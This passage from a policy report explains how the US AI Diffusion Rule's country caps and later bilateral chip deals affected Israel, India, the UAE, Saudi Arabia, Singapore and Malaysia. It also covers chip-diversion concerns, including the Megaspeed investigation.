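Outlook Business named two private projects that might suffer under the export tiers. The conglomerate Reliance was planning a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and the Tata Group was planning AI infrastructure, also with Nvidia. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so one gigawatt would power roughly 700,000 of them.

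The table sets these plans beside the largest Israeli ones. It assumes $25,000 per H100 where only a budget is known.

| Project | H100s, roughly | Share of country cap | Possible route outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's planned national supercomputer | 1,000 | 2% | Small-order exemption |
| Nvidia's server farm in Israel | Up to 20,000 | 40% | Universal validated end user |
| IndiaAI GPUs not yet installed, February 2025 | 4,200 | 8% | Small orders by each cloud company |
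| IndiaAI GPUs added by March 2026 | 23,800 | 48% | Small orders by each cloud company |
| Reliance's data center at Jamnagar, if completed | 700,000 | 1,400% | National validated end user, for less than half |

The Israeli supercomputer, intended for universities and companies, was a project of the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds research and development. Globes wrote that the rule might affect it but quoted nobody from the authority. With 1,000 H100s, the machine would have needed no license. With 1,000 of the newer B200s, it would have exceeded the small-order limit by about a third, but the authority could have stayed within the limit by spreading the purchase over two years. Yair Geva, a technology lawyer at the Israeli firm Herzog Fox & Neeman, told Globes that most orders by Israeli universities, health organizations and technology companies were also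 below the limit.

Nvidia's operations were the largest Israeli interest at stake. The company runs a major research center in Israel, which grew out of its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The Jewish Press (2025) reported in the week of the announcement that Nvidia was investing half a billion dollars in an Israeli server farm. Without special approval, a project of that size could have taken up to 40% of Israel's cap and left less for Israeli companies. But Nvidia, as an American company, could have applied for universal validated end user status, and its Israeli chips would then have counted against its own 7% limit instead of Israel's cap. Globes expected it to get an exemption quickly. Israeli developers could not apply for universal status, so Sheinfeld Engineering, a local company that wanted to build an AI server farm, would have had to compete for a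 share of the cap or seek national validated end user status.

Reliance would also have needed national status for Jamnagar, which allowed only 320,000 H100s by 2027, enough for about 450 megawatts. Since few gigawatt projects reach full size in three years, this limit might not have delayed construction much. Approval was the larger uncertainty. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, pointed out that one approved Indian company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known. They found it implausible that Washington would approve this without assurances from the Indian government. They also doubted that India had the regulatory capacity to track so many chips of different types.

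American cloud companies were the other way to get large data centers into India. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicts that, under the 25% and 7% limits, a company would probably fill most of its quota in three big markets. India was an obvious choice for one of them, so it stood to do better than most Tier 2 countries. But the commentary also predicts that the limits would leave large markets short of chips.

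Chaudhuri and Mohanty report that an executive of an American semiconductor company made a similar point at the April meeting in New Delhi. The executive thought India would soon reach its limits, because the cap covered only about 17,000 next-generation chips and the 7% limit could affect cloud companies already large in India. A chip seller has an interest in saying this, but Google's later plans support the second point. In October 2025, five months after the withdrawal, Google announced a $15 billion, one-gigawatt data center in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. If the center held 700,000 H100-equivalents, Google would have needed ten million worldwide to stay within the 7% limit.

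Judged by the number of chips at stake, India had more reason to object than Israel but protested less strongly. Israel's best argument was military, because its armed forces depend increasingly on AI. Ynet warned that every Israeli acquisition could come to require Washington's approval, which is a serious concern for a country at war even if the purchases are small. The same article overreached in suggesting that future restrictions might stop Palantir, an American data-analysis company, from working with the Israeli army, because the rule did not cover that kind of software.

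India's restraint is harder to explain. Modi was about to negotiate with Trump over tariffs, weapons and energy, and would have gained little from a public quarrel about a rule that Trump had not written. The IT ministry may also have seen no emergency, because it had more GPUs on offer than it had planned for. Either reason would explain what officials said in January, but not fully the ministry's silence in July. The ministry may not have wanted to admit that India had asked for a favor.

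### Explanations for the ranking

US officials gave no public reason for placing either Israel or India in Tier 2 beyond the White House's general remark about technology protection. More specific explanations came from journalists, analysts and the affected governments.

Most explanations for Israel's placement pointed to export controls and China. Globes noted that Israel had not joined the United States in legislation to prevent technology leaks, and six weeks later reported a belief, without naming who held it, that this was why Israel was in Tier 2. This is still inference, but it is better supported than any of the theories about Poland. The United States had a known concern, Israel had committed to look into it, and a law was never passed. In its own statement, the Economy Ministry treated the lack of that law as the problem. The explanation also fits Harithas's inference about matching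 controls.

The Indian case is weaker. Commentators mostly mentioned Russia, from which India has long bought weapons and, since 2022, a great deal of oil. A DIGITIMES report on the chip restrictions referred to India's "enduring ties" with Moscow but did not show that they had caused India's Tier 2 placement. Sahu and Rao warned that allowing Indian companies to re-export chips to Russia might bring further restrictions, but this is not evidence that such re-exports had happened. Closeness to China is an unlikely reason, since Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020.

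The US government already trusted India with other sensitive goods. India's Strategic Trade Authorization-1 status lets American companies ship it many controlled military and dual-use items without individual licenses. Modi and Trump cited this status in their February statement. India also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on such goods. BIS may still have doubted whether Indian authorities would catch servers being shipped on to Russia or China, but it did not say so.

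The US may have placed India in Tier 2 more to prevent smuggling than because of any Indian failing. The Carnegie Endowment had named India as a place where smuggling might move, and a worldwide cap would have closed that route whether or not any chips had already leaked through it.

*Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), found the basis for the country allocations ambiguous. It concluded that a Tier 2 country wanting more computing power would have to align its policy with US export controls. Israel had to finish a law to do this, and India, which has long avoided binding itself to any one great power, might have had to accept American conditions on its trade with Russia. This helps explain why the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*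 welcomed the framework's withdrawal in May 2025 as good for India's "strategic autonomy".

### Access to US chips since the withdrawal

Israel and India both signed new technology documents with Washington in early 2026, when neither was under a cap. Israel signed first, launching a bilateral partnership with the United States on AI and other critical technologies on 16 January. At the ceremony, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called it "another milestone in our unbreakable alliance", according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem*. In December 2025, Israel had joined Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom among the first signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative for secure supply chains in chips and AI, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

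The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026) contains no chip quantities and makes no promise about licenses. It is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. It lists the protection of sensitive research technologies as the first area of cooperation and provides for changes to national law where needed. The earlier American concern about protecting technology therefore outlasted the tiers, and Israel again agreed to work on it.

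India's agreement was a framework for an interim trade deal, published in the Press Information Bureau's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026). In it, the two governments said on 7 February that they would "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other goods for data centers. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including energy, aircraft and technology products. Aryan (2026), in *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*, connected the GPU clause with India's ambition to become a major location for AI data centers. Like the EU's chip pledge, the clause is weak because it names no amount and no buyer. In India's case, though, the purchases were already under way through the IndiaAI Mission and projects like Google's.

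In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia to keep its chips from reaching China. The reported measures focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Analysts quoted in *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected Indian buyers, especially start-ups and small cloud companies, to face more paperwork and longer waits, but did not expect Nvidia to refuse them chips.

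Neither Israel nor India is among the five countries for which BIS added license requirements in November 2026. At the same time, BIS restored older requirements, which had exempted Israel. If BIS kept that exemption, American companies can again ship chips to ordinary buyers in both countries without a license. The main exception is the new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the control's threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. An Indian or Israeli cloud company that rents out more than that to Chinese customers can no longer count on getting chips without a license.

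This access depends on BIS's current judgment about diversion, not on the agreements of early 2026. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on the same day as Israel, but BIS put Singapore on the list of five eleven months later.

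## The Gulf states: from licence delays to direct deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed a US license for every advanced AI chip since 2023, so they lost less from Tier 2 status than Poland or Israel did. Their problem was the cap, because both governments wanted data centers many times larger than it allowed.

### Plans measured in gigawatts

Both governments hope AI will bring in money when oil no longer does. They have cheap energy and plenty of state capital, and they build fast. Before the war with Iran began in February 2026, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the United States, according to a model cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article also quotes a Saudi-based executive who hoped the region would become the "third epicenter" of AI after the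 United States and China.

Gulf companies wanted some of this computing power to train their own advanced models. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, also saw it as something to sell abroad. In October 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Both aims require far more chips than customers in the UAE would use.

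The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* estimates that it could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or one for every 2 kilowatts. The rule's country cap covered about 22,000 B200s, which at that rate would take 44 megawatts, less than 1% of the campus's power. Saudi Arabia planned about 1 gigawatt, and its cap would have filled roughly 4% of that.

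The two governments announced these plans in May 2025, when the cap was already being withdrawn, and might have announced smaller ones if it had stayed in place. But even a tenth of the Abu Dhabi campus would have needed more than eleven times what the UAE's cap allowed.

### Microsoft, G42 and the wait for licenses

The 2023 controls set no timetable for licenses, since US officials decided each application separately.

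Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, announced in April 2024, was the main attempt to speed this up. The US government was not formally a party, but Just Security notes that senior officials publicly supported the deal and that the negotiations centered on security commitments. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* calls the terms stringent and says they included cutting G42's ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. The law firm Steptoe describes a weaker condition, that G42 reduce its partnerships with Chinese firms. This difference matters because G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei were still a possible reason for American caution in late 2025.

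Accepting these terms did not bring the chips quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the Biden administration took months to help broker the Microsoft deal and then failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Microsoft and the Emiratis were frustrated by the wait for licenses.

CEPA thinks the deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule. Like the deal, the rule offered companies large numbers of chips in return for tight security and the removal of Chinese equipment. Under the rule, G42 could have applied to become a national validated end user, but on one reading of the regulation it would first have needed an agreement between the two governments of the kind the Biden administration had just failed to conclude.

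### Quiet in public, busy in Washington

Unlike Polish ministers, Emirati and Saudi officials did not protest publicly. In February 2025 a source familiar with the UAE's AI ambitions told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, only that the American technology industry's criticism of the rule "speaks for itself". Combs's *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions* reports the remark and adds that the US-UAE Business Council was encouraging its members to send the Trump administration comments for its planned AI strategy.

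American companies made the public case instead. Brad Smith's February appeal on behalf of Microsoft also named both Gulf states (Halligan, 2025, *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*). Because Microsoft had invested in G42, it wanted much the same thing as the Emirati government, which therefore had little need to speak publicly.

In March, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, led an Emirati delegation to the White House, where they discussed chips and other topics. Afterwards, the White House announced an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia had promised $600 billion in January.

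By early May, Reuters was reporting that the White House might replace the tiers with government-to-government agreements. According to Combs in *AI chip export rules*, a source told The National that American officials had been describing similar options to the Emirates, without specifics or a final decision. This account comes from an anonymous source on the Emirati side, but the events of the next two weeks fit it well.

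A bilateral deal suited the Gulf states better than a move to Tier 1 would have suited most other countries. The UAE could offer to pay for data centers, including some in the United States, while Poland could offer loyalty and its position on NATO's eastern flank.

### The deals of May 2025

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May, just as BIS announced it would withdraw the rule. During the trip, the UAE and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and presented the Abu Dhabi campus. Its first large part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

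According to press reports that Just Security summarizes, Washington would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies running data centers on the UAE campus. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The buyer was Humain, a new AI company backed by the Saudi government.

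The reports left unclear which Nvidia chip the allotment was counted in. Five years of the allotment would equal exactly the 2.5 million B200s that the campus could hold, which suggests but doesn't prove that the count was in B200s. The table therefore gives both versions and compares each with the UAE's abandoned cap for all of 2025 to 2027.

| One year's reported allotment | Chips | If H100s | If B200s |
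|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 | 2 caps | 4.5 caps |
| American companies | 400,000 | 8 caps | 18 caps |
| Total | 500,000 | 10 caps | 23 caps |

The UAE would therefore have received at least ten times as much in one year as the cap allowed in three. This comparison makes the rule look stricter than it was, because companies with approved status could buy outside the cap.

Whether the rule would have blocked G42's share of the new deal depends on which chip the deal counted. If the unit was the H100, G42 would have held 100,000 chips after one year, 200,000 after two and 300,000 after three. The limits for a national validated end user were 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000. On these figures, an approved G42 could have bought nearly everything the deal promised it, although Steptoe wrote that the rule would have barred G42 and Humain from such orders. If the unit was the B200, Steptoe is right,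 since 300,000 B200s have the computing power of about 680,000 H100s.

The American companies would have faced the 7% limit for universal validated end users. To put 400,000 chips in the UAE, they would have needed a combined 5.7 million worldwide, about 28 times as many as in xAI's Colossus. Repeating this every year would have been very difficult under the rule.

### Slow delivery

The 2023 controls remained after the US withdrew the tiers, so Gulf buyers still needed licenses. The Commerce Department took until November 2025 to authorize chips for G42 and Humain. It allowed each company up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer, faster GB300 chips the day after Trump received the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at the White House.

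Security was one reason for the delay. The department made the exports conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. The Middle East Institute in Washington favors exporting chips to the Gulf but argued that publishing the requirements would give other buyers a clearer idea of what to expect.

The White House had said in May that the UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chips only after pressing the Emiratis to fulfill their investment pledges. The Biden administration had mostly asked for security and distance from China in return for chips, and the Trump administration added investment. The Gulf deals later served as a partial model for a draft chip export rule in 2026.

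The 35,000 GB300s had the computing power of about 133,000 H100s, or 2.7 times one country's cap, but would fill only a 100-megawatt data center. They were also a small part of what the companies had hoped for.

| Company | What it wanted | What Washington authorized | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no fixed limit from July 2026 | A "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026 |
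| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | At least some chips in December 2025 |

By the middle of 2026, G42 had permission for only about half the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national company hold by the end of that year. The large numbers of May 2025 had therefore had little effect a year later. G42 would not necessarily have done better under the rule, however, because BIS might never have approved it.

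By then the Gulf was also at war, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 and Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies. Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in August. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened Stargate UAE in a video, but satellite images suggested that work there was continuing.

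Just Security estimated the cost of the war by assuming a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Even under these fairly mild assumptions, a data center in the UAE would be less profitable than one in the United States.

### The UAE moves up a group

On 10 July 2026 the UAE obtained something close to the Tier 1 status that Poland had asked for. BIS removed the country from two lists of states of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to a list made up mostly of close allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. It does the same for eight American companies operating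 in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The Emirati government was quiet about the tiers in 2025, but it publicly welcomed the US decision to upgrade the UAE's export control classification, according to Ata's *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*.

Just Security called the result "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is fair for the listed buyers, but the UAE did not get quite what Tier 1 had offered, because all other buyers there, including other state-owned companies, still need a license. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the ultimate recipient and every end user must be on the list.

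G42's approval is also temporary. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42. G42 can thus keep its access by becoming American, while the AI Diffusion Rule had offered Tier 2 companies no comparable way to change their status.

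BIS justified the upgrade by the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, the May 2025 cooperation framework and the UAE's help in the war against Iran. India is also a Major Defense Partner, and Israel fought in the same war. Neither got such a rule, but they had less to gain from one because BIS was not then requiring licenses for ordinary buyers in either country. Saudi Arabia needed licenses and got no upgrade. Just Security doubted that favoring the UAE over the Saudis and Israel could last.

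### The position in late 2026

In late October, EconoTimes reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4% of the planned campus, were still due to open before the end of 2026. Nvidia said the same month that its plans in the region had not changed despite the Iran conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

Humain and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large-scale installation from mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). This is less than a twentieth of the 600,000 chips Humain had talked about a year earlier. Weak demand may be part of the reason. Just Security noted that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models.

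Qatar received a deal on 23 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts its value at tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term for advanced AI.) The deal covers 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers in Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Even if all 300,000 were old H100s, they would amount to six times Qatar's cap under the rule. As with the Emirati allotment, most of the chips are for American companies.

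### Diversion and ties to China

The oldest objection to Gulf exports is that China might get the chips or access to them. Both Gulf states trade heavily with China, and members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with Beijing. CEPA added in 2025 that even good security conditions might fail, because the agency that had to enforce them was short of staff and money.

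The July 2026 upgrade made remote access a larger concern, because a Chinese company that can rent chips in Abu Dhabi doesn't need to smuggle them out. Just Security explained that the limits on such rentals had been conditions of individual export licenses, so they no longer applied to buyers who needed no license. It also found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

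Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary as "inaccurate" and argued that raising the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company was one of the main beneficiaries of the change. BIS pointed out that it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to catch illegal buyers. It also kept its general restrictions on prohibited users and uses, which apply even to approved companies.

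Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with much of the remote-access problem. The control on data centers serving Chinese companies in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts how chips are used, so it should also cover G42, despite the July approval. The control's success depends on data centers checking who really owns their customers, and on BIS having enough staff to check the data centers.

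Supporters of the deals, such as the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, also argue that the earlier controls ceded influence over AI in the Middle East to China. But in 2025 Chinese companies could not supply nearly as many chips as the deals covered. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States could therefore have asked for more, because the Gulf states had no other supplier. This is the stronger argument for 2025, and it makes the lack of visible concessions in July 2026 harder to justify.

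### Moving the largest AI systems abroad

Critics also feared that the deals would put the most important AI infrastructure outside the United States. An unnamed administration official conceded that by 2029 the most powerful AI training facility could be in the UAE. The AI Diffusion Rule had aimed to prevent this. In 2025, Just Security also worried that companies able to build in the Gulf would put less pressure on American politicians to speed up permits and power connections at home.

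Defenders answered that American companies would own or run most of the chips, and that Gulf money would also pay for data centers in the United States. MEI describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the total computing power of the United States and its partners matters more than where each data center is.

American ownership only partly answers the objection. A host government controls the land and the electricity, and Just Security considered it possible that a Gulf state might try to seize the chips. The Iranian attacks showed a more immediate danger, since Amazon's ownership did not protect its servers in Bahrain. G42 and Humain have received so few chips that little of the feared offshoring has happened so far.

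### Emirati investments in the Trump family's business

The most personal criticism concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. According to Just Security, the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a stake in it before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm with close links to G42, also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

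The July rule drew new attention to these links because in it BIS says that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a promise it makes to no other company in the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the rule corrupt. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC story, she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She and other Senate Democrats called for hearings.

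The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied that the investment was related to chip policy. CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it, though such a motive would be unlikely to appear in the text of a regulation.

The order of events doesn't show whether the stake led to the approvals. The stake came first, but so did the investment pledges and, in the case of the July rule, the UAE's help against Iran. Any of these could explain the favorable treatment on its own. The long wait for licenses in 2025 is also some evidence against a simple exchange of money for chips. But the president's family profited from a foreign official whose company needed the administration's permission to buy chips, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed a decision.

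## Singapore, Malaysia and the problem of diversion to China

Until January 2025, most companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy any number of American AI chips without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule placed both countries in Tier 2, but its withdrawal that May restored their earlier access. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on both, as well as on Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Chinese companies were using American chips in Southeast Asia, often legally, and were allegedly also receiving chips smuggled from there.

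### How Singapore and Johor became hubs

Singapore is a meeting point for undersea cables, and many multinationals run their Asian business from there. About 6,000 American firms have a presence in the city, according to its digital minister, Josephine Teo (quoted in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, Stan 2026). But Singapore is short of land and electricity. In 2019 it stopped approving new data centers, and when it resumed in 2022 it approved them sparingly. Developers crossed the strait to Johor, Malaysia's southernmost state, where land and electricity were cheaper and the connection to Singapore was nearly as fast.

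Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all investment the country approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). By November the government had approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but only 55 were operating (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

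American cloud companies rent or own much of this space, as do Chinese ones, which have not been able to import the best American chips since 2022. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as companies that could lawfully get computing power from the region's data centers. Their share of the market is uncertain. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity with half of it reserved for Chinese clients, but this claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns future capacity.

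In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of the company's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. The usual explanation is that multinationals centralize their invoices in Singapore and send the servers elsewhere. Even so, American officials could learn little about where the chips were from a sales record that ended in Singapore.

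### Smuggling chips and renting them

Smugglers need a buyer who won't arouse suspicion, such as a company in Singapore or Malaysia that orders servers and assures the supplier that a local data center will use them. Before November 2026, such an order usually needed no license, so no US official reviewed it. The company or an accomplice then ships the servers to China. That shipment violates US export law, and the false assurance may be a crime in the country where the buyer gave it.

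Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. A company based outside China buys the servers, installs them in Johor and sells computing time to a Chinese customer. The customer's engineers connect over the internet, upload their data and download a trained model. The chips stay in the building, so an inspector would find none missing.

For years, US export law controlled the chips themselves but treated their use from abroad as a service, which it allowed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

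However, the legality depended on who owned the servers. Since 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a license for advanced chips wherever it is located, so a Singaporean firm secretly owned by a Chinese one could break the law even if its servers never left Johor. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS's November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers.

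A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips just as it can on smuggled ones. The difference matters greatly to Washington, which can still cut off a rental after the chips have been delivered but has no such control over smuggled chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule's country cap would have limited the number of chips in Malaysia, and so the number available to smuggle or rent out, but it did not depend on who rented them.

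### Quiet reactions to Tier 2 status

Singapore and Malaysia did not campaign publicly against their ranking the way Poland did. Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the United States wanted Malaysia to track every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips into the country. In early May, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his negotiations with the United States covered both continued access to high-end AI chips and tariffs on medicines. A few days later, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the tiers. The documented statements from Indonesia and Thailand date from 2026 and were responses to the later license requirement.

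Singapore and Malaysia may have avoided a public quarrel partly because American companies, including Oracle with its large Malaysian business, were already complaining. A quarrel would also have drawn attention to where the chips went, which was awkward for both governments. Poland could openly question its restrictions with little risk of such scrutiny.

### What the cap would have done to planned projects

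At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the country cap comes to about 70 megawatts. The table compares this with data-center plans in the two countries. Data centers also store files and run ordinary software, so the last two columns assume, for illustration, that only a fifth of the power goes to AI chips.

| Plan | Power | H100s if a fifth is for AI | Country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity Singapore planned in 2024 | At least 300 MW | 43,000 | 0.9 |
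| Malaysian capacity projected for 2027 | 3,500 MW | 500,000 | 10 |
| All data centers Malaysia had approved by November 2026 | 23,500 MW | 3.4 million | 67 |

Singapore might have stayed within its cap, but Malaysia would have reached its own with AI chips in just 2% of the capacity projected for 2027. The figure for all approved projects is much less reliable, since more than half were not yet operating. Mustaffa's source also said that operators sometimes contract for more electricity than they need, because locking in the price can be worth more to them than the penalty for leaving some unused.

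Malaysia could have gone well beyond 50,000 chips through companies with approved status, but only on conditions set by the US government. American cloud companies would have needed about 7.1 million H100s worldwide to put 500,000 there under the 7% limit. A single Malaysian operator could have held 320,000 by 2027 if BIS had given it national approval. Chinese-owned operators could not have obtained approved status, since BIS would have treated them as Chinese.

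The cap would therefore have hurt Malaysia more than any other Southeast Asian country with known plans on this scale, and far more than it would have hurt Poland, whose government protested loudly. It would also have pushed the industry toward American companies and a few approved local ones, roughly as BIS's November 2026 rule does.

### Singapore's fraud case and Malaysia's permits

In February 2025, six weeks after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the Singaporean government said it did not know whether they had stayed there.

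At $25,000 per H100, $390 million would buy 15,600 chips, about a third of one country's cap. The true number was probably lower, because a server costs more than the chips in it.

The charges concern deception in Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A conviction would show that the men misled their suppliers, but would not by itself show that the chips reached China. The wider inquiry was still open in November 2026. Garekar reports that it extends to Super Micro, an American server maker and key Nvidia partner, and that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. Stan reports that Teo declined to discuss the complaint.

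Malaysia acted a few months after Singapore. In July 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The press had reported ten days earlier that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so the permit requirement was probably meant in part to prevent them.

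The permit gave Malaysian customs its own legal reason to stop a shipment to China. It did not apply to renting, since rented chips don't cross the border. It also doesn't seem to have produced a clear record of the chips' movements. On 13 November 2026, sixteen months later, the trade ministry said it was still checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left again (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

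### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, after suspicious activity suggested it might have sent restricted chips to buyers in China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) summarizes the US Commerce and Justice departments' account of what followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

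The largest published allegation, reported by Ang, is that Megaspeed funneled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections, according to Ang. At $25,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy about 300,000 H100s, six times a country cap.

It is less clear what "funneled" means. If Megaspeed shipped the chips to China, it was smuggling on an enormous scale. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, much of the business may have been legal at the time. The evidence made public points in both directions:

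- The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan. This describes remote access, though it leaves open who really paid for the chips and controlled them.
- Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. As Ang recounts, they found unused server racks with no graphics processors in them, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips at that site. The chips could have gone to China, to another Megaspeed data center, or nowhere near Indonesia in the first place.

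On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Six were affiliated with Megaspeed, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Exporters now need a license to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. According to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), the investigations in both countries were still open at the time.

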